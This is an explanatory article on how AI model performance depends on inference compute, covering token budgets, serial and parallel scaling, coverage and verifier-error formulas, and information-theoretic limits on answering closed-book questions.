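# How Much Capability Depends on Inference Compute in Different Kinds of Task

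## What inference compute is and how its effect on performance is measured

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. Training sets the model's internal numbers, usually over weeks or months on a large cluster of chips. Inference is running the trained model to answer a question or carry out a task. Inference compute, which many papers call test-time compute, is the computation this takes.

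Older scaling laws related performance to training compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes more recent work on test-time scaling, which moves part of the computation to inference by having a fixed model use more compute on each question. On hard reasoning tasks, a smaller model that uses inference compute well can beat a larger one, but the gains depend on the task and on how the system uses the extra computation.

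### Tokens, reasoning and budgets

Researchers usually count inference compute in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them* estimates that an English token is about four characters, or three quarters of a word. Each new token takes a pass through the model's network, so token counts track computation fairly well within one model. They track it less well across models, because a pass through a larger network takes more computation and because different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens.

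Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, trying an approach and often going back over it. The user may never see this text, but OpenAI counts these reasoning tokens as output tokens.

Developers can influence how long a model reasons. OpenAI's interface has a reasoning-effort setting whose values range, depending on the model, from none through low, medium and high to max. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* recommends the xhigh setting only where the developer's own tests show a benefit that justifies the extra delay and cost. An effort setting guides the model but does not fix the number of tokens, so its effect on compute varies a great deal. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of whether models can sort scattered information into a coherent hierarchy, reports that high effort raised the token use of GPT-5.6 Terra by only 12%, with no gain in score. In *Test-Time Scaling in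 Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the small open model gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics, and 16% of its high-effort responses hit a limit of 81,920 tokens, while none of its low-effort responses did. When a study finds no difference between two effort settings, the higher setting may have added very little compute.

A token budget limits compute more firmly, because the run ends when the count reaches the limit. Here, an inference cap means a limit of this kind on the compute a model may use on one task. Budgets can apply at more than one level. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, allowed 16,000 reasoning tokens for each model call, but between 5 and 30 million tokens for a whole run of many calls. The whole-run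 budget covers input as well as output. An agent, a model that works step by step through tools such as a command line, usually rereads the record of its earlier steps at each call, so a run of several million tokens may contain far fewer tokens of new text.

### Serial and parallel scaling

Serial scaling uses extra compute to lengthen a single attempt, so that later steps can build on earlier ones. Suppose a model must find the smallest whole number that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3, 3 when divided by 5, and 2 when divided by 7. With a small token budget, it stops at 8, which meets only the first two conditions. With more tokens, it continues the same attempt, finds that 8 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 7, and adds 15, which keeps the first two remainders unchanged, to get the correct answer, 23.

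Parallel scaling uses the extra compute for several independent attempts. If the model answers the same question five times on the small budget, it might return 8 three times and 23, the correct answer, twice. The question then counts as solved under coverage, also written pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. A user who takes the most common answer still gets 8. To get 23, the user needs a verifier, something that judges candidate answers. Here three short divisions are enough. In other tasks the verifier may be a proof checker, a set of unit tests, a person or another model, and it may be wrong. The generation–verification gap is the difference between how often a model produces a correct answer among its attempts and how often someone can pick that answer out. Coverage is therefore an upper bound on how often a user can get a correct answer by choosing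 among the attempts.

Many systems mix the two forms, and some search over unfinished attempts, dropping the unpromising ones early and using the saved compute on the rest. Hariri and colleagues object to grouping all of these under a single "budget", because two systems with the same token count may differ in what they can find and in how they fail. They also want the count to include discarded attempts and the verifier's work.

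Generating tokens in parallel takes less time than generating the same number serially, so *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) counts both total and sequential tokens. Ten parallel attempts of 10,000 tokens each use 100,000 total tokens but only 10,000 sequential tokens, the length of the longest attempt. Total tokens measure overall compute, while sequential tokens indicate the shortest time in which the answer could arrive. A cap on total tokens therefore restricts both serial and parallel scaling, whereas a deadline hardly restricts parallel scaling if there are enough machines.

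### Drawing a compute curve

A compute curve plots performance against inference compute. Hariri and colleagues write it as

G(B) = E[U(output at budget B)],

where B is the budget, U is the score of the output the system returns, and the average E runs over tasks and over the randomness in the model's sampling. The budget axis is usually logarithmic, so that the step from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens is as wide as the step from 1 million to 10 million.

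One way to obtain the curve is to run the system separately at each budget, as *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) did at 32 budgets between 500 and 16,000 tokens. The other is to run it with a single large budget and record when it succeeds, which takes much less compute on long tasks. McFadyen and colleagues do this by noting the token count at which each run first reached its best score. They count the run's score as zero before that point and as its best score from then on, and average over all runs. If one of four runs succeeds after 20,000 tokens, one after 200,000, one after 2 million and one never, the curve rises to 25% at 20,000 tokens, 50% at 200,000 and 75% at 2 million.

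These two kinds of curve can differ because the first can fall and the second cannot. In the second, a run keeps the credit for a correct answer even if the model later abandons it. *When More Thinking Hurts* found a curve of the first kind that fell. The accuracy of two open models on problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, peaked at about 12,000 tokens and then declined. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, raises a further difficulty in a 2026 note on capability metrics. A worker with a day approaches a problem differently from a worker with a week, so the first day of a week-long run is not a fair sample of a one-day run. METR argues that the two curves are comparable only if each run depends on its past and not on expectations about what is to come.

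Noise in the score can also make a best-so-far curve rise when the agent has made no real progress. In a separate post on what it calls the expenditure horizon, METR (2026) let agents work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model in the shortest time. The curves for GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 rose as the agents spent more, but when METR measured their final algorithms again, it found no improvement over the starting point. The agents had tried many variants, and the best measurement was due to luck. Experiments made up roughly 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, so counting only tokens would understate what agents consume in research tasks of this kind.

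### Reading the curve

Steepness comes first. On a logarithmic axis the natural unit is points gained per tenfold increase in tokens, and the imaginary curve above gains 25. A plateau is the part of a curve where more compute adds almost nothing. To decide whether a curve has reached one by the end of a test, McFadyen and colleagues compute

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log10(2),

where y is the score in per cent and the cap is the largest budget tested. The numerator is the gain from the last doubling of tokens. Since a doubling is about 0.301 of a tenfold step on the logarithmic scale, dividing by log10(2) converts that gain into points per tenfold. With invented numbers, take a cap of 10 million tokens, a score of 62% at the cap and a score of 59% at 5 million. Then g = 3 / 0.301, or about 10 points per tenfold. McFadyen and colleagues treat a value under 1 as weak remaining growth, which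 means a gain of less than about 0.3 points over the last doubling.

That threshold is small given how little data is behind it. Their FrontierMath set has 12 very hard mathematics problems with answers that a program can check, and each model makes five runs per problem under each condition. One extra success among those 60 runs during the last doubling puts g at about 5.5, so on FrontierMath the measure can show only no growth or a lot of it. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, one extra success in the last doubling gives a g of about 0.7, and two give 1.3. Because one or two runs can decide the verdict, the shape of the whole curve is better evidence than the slope at its end.

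If the curve of score against compute is still rising where the test stops, the final score is a lower bound on what the model can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* makes this point with its own suite of short cybersecurity tasks, about 8% of which no model solved with fewer than 10 million tokens. A flat curve is harder to interpret. The model may lack a skill or fact that more compute won't supply, or it may have solved nearly all the tasks. A time limit, a step limit or poor handling of a long record of earlier steps can also flatten the curve, in which case a better test set-up might remove the plateau.

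Some researchers compress the curve into one number. *LLM Complexity* (2026) takes the area under the accuracy curve, with the budget on a logarithmic scale so that the largest budgets do not dominate, and rescales it to lie between 0 and 1. This area is useful for ranking many tasks by how many tokens they demand, but it does not show how accuracy changes with the budget, which matters most for a cap. A task on which accuracy stays middling at every budget can have the same area as one on which accuracy rises from zero to nearly perfect.

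### Log-linear and power-law returns

METR describes two common shapes for curves that have not levelled off. Under log-linear returns, s = a + b·log10(x), where x is compute and s is the score, so every tenfold increase in compute adds b points. Under a power law, s = c·x^r, so every tenfold increase multiplies the score by the same factor. The exponent r is the elasticity, roughly the percentage by which the score rises when compute rises by 1%, and it is the same everywhere on the curve. A log-linear curve is a straight line when only the compute axis is logarithmic, and a power law is straight when both axes are.

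A logarithmic curve and a power-law curve are easy to confuse over a short range. In this invented example, both start from a score of 40 at 1 million tokens. The logarithmic curve gains 10 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, and the power-law curve has an elasticity of 0.1.

| Tokens | Log-linear | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 40 | 40 |
| 10 million | 50 | 50.4 |
| 100 million | 60 | 63.4 |
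| 1 billion | 70 | 79.8 |
| 10 billion | 80 | 100.5 |

The two curves would be hard to distinguish in an experiment that stopped at 100 million tokens and had a few hundred runs, yet they predict quite different results for the next hundredfold increase in tokens. If the score is a percentage, the last entry is impossible, and the log-linear curve would also give an impossible score two steps later. A power law suits a quantity without a ceiling, such as how many times faster a program has become, and METR notes that economists commonly use one to describe the returns to human research effort. METR also says that a given task may follow neither shape.

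On both curves in the table, each additional token improves performance by much less as token use grows. On the log-linear curve, the first ten points take 9 million extra tokens and the next ten take 90 million. Whether the extra tokens are worthwhile depends on how much the added points matter, which varies along the scale. METR notes that going from 95% to 100% reliability can matter far more than going from 40% to 45%. It suggests counting "nines" instead, so that a move from 90% to 99% is as large as a move from 99% to 99.9%. A curve that looks flat near the top in percentage points may still be rising on that scale.

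### When one score is enough, and what a cap takes away

A score at a single budget is enough when the curve levels off early and the budget is well past that point. Otherwise the score reflects both the model's ability and the tester's choice of budget. Evaluators sometimes have a good reason to keep the budget low, such as preventing every model from scoring near the maximum, but readers then need to know the budget, which is often unreported. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources for the benchmarks they used, and 42 gave no token limit.

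Varying one model's compute budget isolates the effect of compute better than comparing different models does. In one family of *InfoOrgBench* tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol used about five times as many tokens as Claude Sonnet 5.5 and scored 3.2 points higher; in another, it used about four times as many and scored 27.1 points higher. This suggests that performance on the second family depends more on compute, but the models also differ in many other ways, and their token counts are not fully comparable.

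With such a curve in hand, the effect of an inference cap is the drop from the curve's height at a large budget to its height at the cap. Cutting a budget from 10 million tokens to 1 million costs 10 points on the log-linear curve in the table and nothing at all on a curve that went flat at 100,000. So the question is for which kinds of task a cap lowers what a model can do, and by how much. AISI lists a version of it among its open problems and suspects that extra compute pays best where a model can check its work and recover from mistakes. The domains to compare are these:

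- competition mathematics, formal proof and competitive programming, where a program can often check the answer;
- closed-book questions, which the model must answer from what it stored in training, without search or documents;
- open-ended tasks such as medical advice, where judges work from written criteria or preferences;
- long agentic tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity, where a single attempt can run to millions of tokens.

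## Theory: extra attempts help as far as answers can be checked

The simplest theory of how extra inference compute helps concerns parallel scaling, in which a model makes several attempts at the same problem. The result depends on coverage, which is the probability that at least one attempt is correct, and on the probability that the user ends up with a correct answer. Short formulas give both probabilities without assuming anything about how the model reasons.

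### Coverage for one task

Let p be the chance that a single attempt solves the task. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Coverage is what remains:

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p is 1%, ten attempts give a coverage of 9.6%, a hundred give about 63% (1 − 0.99^100), and a thousand give almost 100%. For any small p, 1/p attempts give about 63%. Coverage follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the number of attempts on a logarithmic axis, and raising it from 10% to 90% takes about 22 times as many attempts. So for a single task, extra attempts help mainly within a range of a little more than one order of magnitude.

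### From one task to a whole benchmark

Compute curves for whole benchmarks, by contrast, tend to rise slowly and steadily over several orders of magnitude, because a benchmark averages many S-curves that start to climb at different points. For example, an invented benchmark might have four equal groups of tasks, with p values of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%.

| Attempts | p = 10% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | Whole benchmark |
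|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 65% | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 19% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 9.5% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 91% |

After the first ten attempts, each tenfold increase in attempts adds 23 to 25 points, so the curve is nearly straight on a logarithmic axis. This is because each increase brings another group of tasks into the range where its success rate rises steeply.

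Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, derived the general condition. If the density of tasks near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1), then for large k the share of unsolved tasks shrinks in proportion to k^(−b), and the converse also holds under mild assumptions. They prove this for the negative logarithm of coverage, which nearly equals the unsolved share once that share is small. With b = 0.3, each tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves the unsolved share. The speed of improvement at large budgets therefore depends on how many nearly impossible tasks the benchmark contains.

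Coverage estimated from an average success rate can therefore be far too high. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on 128 competition-style problems from the MATH dataset. The model's average success rate is 27%. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would give a coverage of 96%. Using the measured success rate for each problem gives 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128.

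Log-linear curves can have causes other than a spread of difficulty. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) derives the same shape by modelling reasoning as a random walk over a graph of learned skills. The model covers single long chains of reasoning as well as repeated attempts. A log-linear curve is therefore weak evidence about what produced it.

### The first large test

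*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) was the first large test of repeated sampling. Its models are far behind current ones, but later work still draws on its data. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and its 70B version made 10,000 independent attempts at each problem in four sets: GSM8K (mathematics word problems), MATH (harder ones), a set of formal proofs, and CodeContests (competitive programming). On a fifth set, SWE-bench Lite, a DeepSeek model tried to fix real bugs in software repositories, with up to 250 attempts per bug.

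Coverage rose smoothly on all five, and on the first four it did so over four orders of magnitude of attempts. Some of the weakest models gained most. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, went from 0.27% on MATH with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, the DeepSeek model went from 15.9% to 56%. Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed the Pythia attempts on MATH and found that each problem followed the steep single-task curve while the average followed a power law, as their theory predicts.

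Proof checkers and unit tests could pick out the correct answers in three of the five problem sets. GSM8K and MATH had no such tool, so Brown and colleagues tried three ways of choosing a final answer: the most common one, the one with the highest score from a reward model (a model trained to rate answers), and a vote weighted by those scores. All three improved at first and levelled off at around a hundred to a few hundred attempts. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct attempt) rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.4% at 10,000, while accuracy with the best of the three methods rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

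Voting stalls because a correct answer that turns up once in a thousand attempts does not change which answer is most common. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) states more generally that, without a sound verifier, accuracy cannot exceed the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is right. The reward model's failure is less inevitable, because there were sound solutions for a better verifier to find. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of reasoning behind correct GSM8K answers and judged more than 90% of them sound, even on problems that the model rarely solved.

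### Verifiers that make mistakes

Suppose a verifier accepts a correct answer with probability s and a wrong one with probability f. One attempt produces an accepted correct answer with probability ps and an accepted wrong answer with probability (1 − p)f. Among accepted answers, the share that are correct is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

The number of attempts k does not appear in this formula. With p = 0.01, s = 0.9 and f = 0.05, the share is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or about 15%. With f = 0.001 it is about 90%. If the user submits one accepted answer at random, and nothing when the verifier accepts nothing, the chance of submitting a correct answer is this share multiplied by the chance that the verifier accepts at least one of the k attempts. Iyengar proves this formula and extends it to mixtures of models. For p = 0.01 and s = 0.9 it gives these figures:

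| Attempts | Coverage | f = 0 | f = 0.001 | f = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.6% | 8.6% | 7.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 60% | 57% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 90% | 15% |

With few attempts, a verifier's mistakes matter little, because wrong acceptances lower the probability of success by at most kf. With many attempts, they determine the result, because a verifier that accepts wrong answers limits the success rate no matter how many attempts the user makes. One that rejects some correct answers only makes the user wait for more attempts. Such rejections were common in Brown and colleagues' study, where the tests for 35 of 122 CodeContests problems rejected a solution that the dataset lists as correct.

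The ceiling also depends on difficulty. With s = 0.9 and f = 0.05, it is about 95% on a task that the model solves half the time, but 15% on the task with p = 1%. In compute curves, nearly all the growth in coverage at large budgets comes from tasks with small p, where a fixed verifier is least reliable. To keep the ceiling from dropping on these tasks, the verifier's rate of wrong acceptances has to fall roughly as fast as p does.

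Unit tests that miss bugs limit the benefit of extra attempts. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) let models resample until their code passed the original tests of HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks, and then checked the accepted code against much larger hidden test suites. Several weaker models could not match one attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited resampling, because too much of the code that passed was wrong. When wrong submissions were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and it could be zero if the penalty for a bug exceeded the value of a correct program. Later passes are more likely to be false because the tasks that need many attempts are the hard ones.

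Stroebl and colleagues report that weaker models produce more false positives, while Iyengar reports that f rises with capability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o on HumanEval tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.97 across 17 models. Both findings can hold because the first study appears to measure the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and the second the chance that a wrong answer is accepted. If a strong model has p = 0.9 and f = 0.31, and a weak one has p = 0.1 and f = 0.015, with s = 1 for both, about 3% of the strong model's accepted answers are wrong, compared with about 12% of the weak model's. Because a stronger model's mistakes can be harder to catch, a verifier that worked well for an older model may need to be tested again on a newer one.

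### Narrowing the gap with better verifiers

Since the verifier sets the ceiling, much recent work spends compute on checking. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) introduces Weaver, a system that combines 33 individually unreliable reward models and language-model judges. Weaver turns each score into a vote to accept or reject. It estimates each verifier's accuracy from the pattern of agreement among them, using correct labels for only about 1% of the data, and gives more weight to the more accurate ones. The results below are for 100 attempts by Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, on GPQA Diamond (very hard science questions) and on average over four benchmarks.

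| Method | GPQA Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| Majority vote | 47.4% | 72.2% |
| Plain average of ten reward models | 41.3% | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 72.1% | 87.7% |
| Perfect verifier (coverage) | 81.0% | 91.9% |

Weaver closes most of the gap, while the plain average of ten well-regarded reward models closes none of it on GPQA Diamond. The bottom row calls for some caution because GPQA questions are multiple choice with four options, so random guessing would reach over 99% coverage in 20 attempts. Coverage on such a test is a poor measure of what the model knows, and part of the gap measured against it comes from correct guesses.

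Estimating verifiers' accuracy from their agreement works best if they make mistakes independently, and language models often don't. Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *FUSE* that an established statistical method that relies on independence did worse than a plain average in 7 of 10 settings. FUSE first adjusts the cut-off at which each verifier's score counts as an acceptance, to reduce a measurable sign of dependence. It then estimates accuracies, without needing any labels. It performed about as well as Weaver and beat both voting and plain averaging everywhere except on International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist problems, where a plain average was already about as good as any combination of those verifiers.

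How far such gains carry over to new settings is uncertain. Iyengar took Weaver's scores for attempts by a slightly older Llama model and submitted the top-scoring attempt each time. On MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, this gave 86 to 93% accuracy, against about 81% when a judge chose. On a larger set of GPQA questions it gave about 43%, below the 46 to 49% from a single call to a judge. This doesn't contradict the 72.1% result, which came from different questions and a different generating model, but it shows that a selection method can be more accurate than an alternative on one benchmark and less accurate on another.

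Asking more judges also has mixed results. In Iyengar's analysis, with very many attempts, a majority vote over several judge calls raises the ceiling only if it multiplies the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a smaller factor than that of correct ones. On MATH-500, moving from one call to nine raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct ones. The factor was larger for wrong answers, and verified success barely moved. A third of the wrong answers had each been accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so further votes mostly repeated a shared mistake. On GPQA, nine calls cut the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a quarter and added 4.8 points at 64 attempts.

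### Does ease of checking explain the differences between domains?

Many tasks are far easier to check than to solve. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives sudoku as an example and stresses how much this asymmetry matters for training with reinforcement learning. If the idea also applies to inference, extra compute should help most in formal proof, where a checker accepts no wrong proofs, less in programming, where tests miss some bugs, and least where no reliable check exists. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) argues that with a perfect verifier, coverage (the chance that at least one attempt is correct) can approach 1, and the user receives a correct answer whenever there is one. Where people disagree about what counts as correct, however, no deterministic verifier can be perfect.

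*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), the most direct recent test of this idea, partly supports it. The paper compared how accurately models solve tasks with how accurately they check proposed solutions. Checking accuracy was high relative to solving accuracy in competition and school mathematics, sudoku and a standard logic puzzle called 3SAT, and adding a verifier helped most on these tasks. Matrix multiplication was an exception, which the paper attributes to the lack of a shortcut for checking the product. A shortcut does exist in principle, since multiplying both sides of the claimed equation by a random vector and comparing the results takes far fewer operations than redoing the product. The finding may therefore reflect how language models check answers more than how hard the check has to be. The paper also cites earlier work in which models could not improve their own answers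 to factual questions, where checking takes the same knowledge as answering.

Other evidence fits this theory less well. In Brown and colleagues' data, every Pythia model scored zero on CodeContests after 10,000 attempts per problem, while Pythia-160M reached a coverage of 57% on MATH. CodeContests comes with automatic tests and MATH does not, but the tests couldn't help because none of the attempts were correct. Iyengar's CodeContests experiments used Llama-3 and Gemma models, with the public tests as verifier. Under a good strategy for allocating compute, the models solved 2.9% of tasks with enough compute for four attempts by an 8B model and 15.3% with enough for 256. The gains were small because the models almost never solved most of the tasks, not because of the verifier, since public tests rarely accept wrong programs.

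A domain's reputation for being easy to check is also a poor guide to how reliable a particular verifier is. Math is usually considered easy to check, and its answers are easy to check against a key, but a user who has the key does not need the model. On MATH-500, a single language-model judge accepted about half of the wrong answers.

Easy checking helps select a correct answer from many attempts, but it doesn't make the attempts more likely to include one. A domain gains much from repeated attempts only if p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is small but large enough for the budget to make a success likely, and if f, the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer, is small compared with p. Formal proof can have an excellent verifier, but extra attempts may still help little if the model is too weak to prove the theorems.

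### Four complications

If a model has no chance of solving a task in one attempt (p = 0), coverage stays at zero for any number of attempts k. Brown and colleagues point out that p is never exactly zero for a model that gives some probability to every possible text. In practice, though, p = 10^−12 is no different from zero. An experiment cannot tell them apart either, since 10,000 failures in a row show with 95% confidence only that p is below about 0.03%. One common cause of such a low p is that the model lacks a fact it needs, which more attempts cannot supply.

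The coverage formula assumes that attempts at a given task are independent, which is true of separate samples from one model. But if the model approaches a problem in the same wrong way every time, its p on that problem is tiny, and any vote will choose the wrong answer it keeps producing. Training can make this more common. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, applied a standard reinforcement-learning method to Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy with one attempt rose from 19.1% to 37.1%, but coverage with 32 attempts rose only from 66.5% to 71.7%, so the extra attempts added about 35 points instead of 47. The average number of distinct approaches among 16 correct solutions to a problem also fell, from 1.96 to 1.76. The trained model was still better at every budget they report.

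Models tend to fail on the same problems, which limits the benefit of adding a second model. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on individual MATH problems. Mixing the two added 1.6 points, whereas it would have added about 5 if their failures were independent.

An inference cap covers the verifier's tokens as well as the generator's. Suppose each attempt has a p = 1% chance of being correct and the budget allows 100 attempts with no checking. Coverage, the chance that at least one attempt is correct, is then 63%. If checking each attempt takes one judge call that uses as much compute as the attempt, the budget allows 50 attempts and coverage drops to 39%. With nine calls per attempt, it allows ten attempts and coverage is 9.6%. Running a proof checker or a test suite takes almost no model compute, so a cap reduces coverage more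 on tasks where the verifier is a language model. Weaver's 33 verifiers must each read every attempt, which is why Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a small model, with 400 million parameters, to imitate their combined verdict. It kept about 98% of the accuracy with a small fraction of the compute, though they tested it on questions from the same benchmarks it had trained on.

Checking can also lower the success rate when there are few attempts. In Iyengar's analysis of an agent that fixes software bugs, submitting the only attempt solved 32.5% of issues. Submitting it only if a language-model judge rated it above 0.5 solved 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct fixes and there was no second attempt. Iyengar found no fixed rule for balancing generating and checking that was right everywhere. Nine judge calls per attempt was never the best choice, and a single call was right for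 MATH-500 but lost 2.6 points on GPQA.

*Long tasks with no signal on the way.* A long task can use compute very inefficiently even when its final result can be checked reliably. If a model gets each of 20 steps right 80% of the time and one mistake spoils the result, a full attempt succeeds with probability 0.8^20, or about 1.2%. A user who can check only the finished product then needs 87 attempts on average, or about 1,700 steps. If each step can be checked and redone until it is right, the average is 25 steps. Real tasks fall somewhere between, since agents notice some of their own mistakes and can often undo them.

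Evidence on this point is thin. In Brown and colleagues' study, each SWE-bench Lite attempt was a whole session of reading and editing code, and hidden tests checked the result only at the end. Coverage still climbed to 56%, so repeated full attempts do work on tasks of that size. But a programmer fixing a new bug does not have the hidden tests. When a language model judged the attempts instead, on the related SWE-bench Verified with budgets of 1 to 16 attempts, the best way of setting the judge's threshold beat submitting a random attempt by only 3.6 points on average, by Iyengar's figures. A task's length alone does not determine how hard its answers are to check. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) counted the tool calls that models needed to find hard-to-locate information on the web and to verify a proposed answer. Verifying usually took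 fewer calls, and the difference grew as the questions got harder.

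## Theory: longer reasoning cannot supply a missing fact

If a model never learned a fact, making many attempts will not reliably produce it. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) argue in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* that neither longer reasoning (serial scaling) nor more attempts (parallel scaling) can help if training left no trace of the fact in the model. Their proof concerns closed-book questions.

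### Arbitrary facts

Zhao and colleagues borrow their formal description of such questions from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), which uses it to explain why models state plausible falsehoods. A fact is arbitrary if no general pattern helps to predict it. Formally, each question c has a finite set of candidate answers, exactly one of which is correct. Every candidate is equally likely to be correct, and the answers to different questions are independent. A stranger's birthday comes close to this definition, since there are 365 candidates, ignoring leap years, and knowing a million other people's birthdays does not help. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) contrasts arbitrary facts with systematic ones, such as the results of arithmetic, which a model can predict by learning the rule from other examples.

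How many arbitrary facts a model lacks depends on how often each appears in its training text. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because the text repeats it many times. Following an idea of Alan Turing's, Kalai and colleagues use the share of facts that appear exactly once to estimate how much the text left out. If 20% of the birthday facts in the text appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong after pretraining. This assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match actual frequencies.

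### Extra compute as processing of a fixed model's outputs

In the proof, a system may send the trained model k queries, choosing each one based on the earlier replies, and then compute a final answer from the queries and replies. This covers a long chain of reasoning, a vote over many samples and any mixture of the two. The system may also read the probabilities the model gives to candidate answers, but it may not consult any other source.

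Let A be the correct answer, M the trained model, T the record of queries and replies, and R the final answer. Influence runs in one direction:

A → M → T → R.

The truth affects the model through training, the record reflects the truth only through the model, and the final answer reflects it only through the record. A standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, then gives

I(A; R | c) ≤ I(A; T | c) ≤ I(A; M | c).

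Here I(A; M | c) is the mutual information between the answer and the model for a given question c, which measures how much knowing the model reduces uncertainty about the answer. One bit of information halves the number of equally likely candidates. Identifying a birthday takes log2(365), or about 8.5 bits, and learning the month supplies about 3.6 of them. The inequality means that the final answer cannot carry more information about the truth than the model already held, however large k is. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introductory text, notes that processing can still help by reducing noise or making a calculation feasible.

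Mutual information is an average over possible cases. The proof treats both the truth and the result of training as random, as if someone redrew everybody's birthday, retrained the model and asked the question again. A model with no information can therefore still guess the answer to a particular question correctly, but extra compute can't make it guess correctly more often.

### What the bound says about a birthday

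Fano's inequality, another standard result, turns this limit on information into a limit on accuracy:

error ≥ 1 − (I + log 2) / log m.

The error is the probability that the system does not return the correct answer, so "I don't know" counts as an error. I is the information that the trained model holds about the answer, I(A; M | c), and m is the number of candidates. Log m is the information needed to single out one candidate, so I / log m is roughly the fraction of this that the model holds. The log 2 is a one-bit allowance from the proof. The logarithms can use any base, as long as it is the same throughout.

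For a birthday that the training text never mentioned, I = 0 and m = 365. With natural logarithms, the bound is 1 − 0.693 / 5.900, so the error is at least about 88%. Blind guessing is wrong 364 times in 365, or 99.7% of the time.

The difference comes from a simplification in the proof, so it does not mean that more compute could raise accuracy to 12%. The proof includes a term for the uncertainty about whether the final answer is right. This term is at most one bit, and the proof replaces it with one bit. A blind guess at a birthday is almost certainly wrong, so in that case the term is only about 0.03 bits. If the system always names a date, keeping the exact term and counting only the 364 other dates as alternatives raises the bound on the error rate to 99.7%, which is exactly the error rate of blind guessing.

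The simple version is weaker still when there are few candidates:

| Candidates (m) | Minimum error from the bound, I = 0 | Error of blind guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 75% |
| 365 | 88% | 99.7% |
| 1 million | 95% | 99.9999% |

On a true-or-false question, the bound does not rule out any error rate. Partial knowledge also widens the gap between the bound and the actual error rate. If the model knows only the month of birth, the bound falls to 46%, but the best possible guess is still wrong about 97% of the time. The formula therefore guarantees a minimum error rate but is a poor predictor of actual accuracy.

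Zhao and colleagues also treat the case in which some candidates are likelier than others. The bound becomes

error ≥ (H − I − log 2) / log m,

where H is the uncertainty about the answer, given only the question. Suppose a question asks for the birthplace of a little-known player in a league where 80% of players come from one country. A model that knows nothing about the player can name that country and be right 80% of the time. H is small here, and the bound is correspondingly weak.

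The bound also implies that longer reasoning can add wrong answers if it makes a model answer more often. If a model has no information about a set of birthdays and answers 30% of the questions, almost all of those answers will be wrong. If longer reasoning leads it to answer 60%, it will give about twice as many wrong answers and almost no more correct ones. Zhao and colleagues point out that experiments are needed to determine whether longer reasoning does make models answer more often.

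### Information-limited and compute-limited tasks

Zhao and colleagues call a task information-limited if the model holds too little information about the answer, and compute-limited if it has enough information but has not yet fully extracted or used it. Their theorem puts a low ceiling only on information-limited tasks. On a compute-limited task, I is large, so the ceiling is high and leaves room for extra compute to help.

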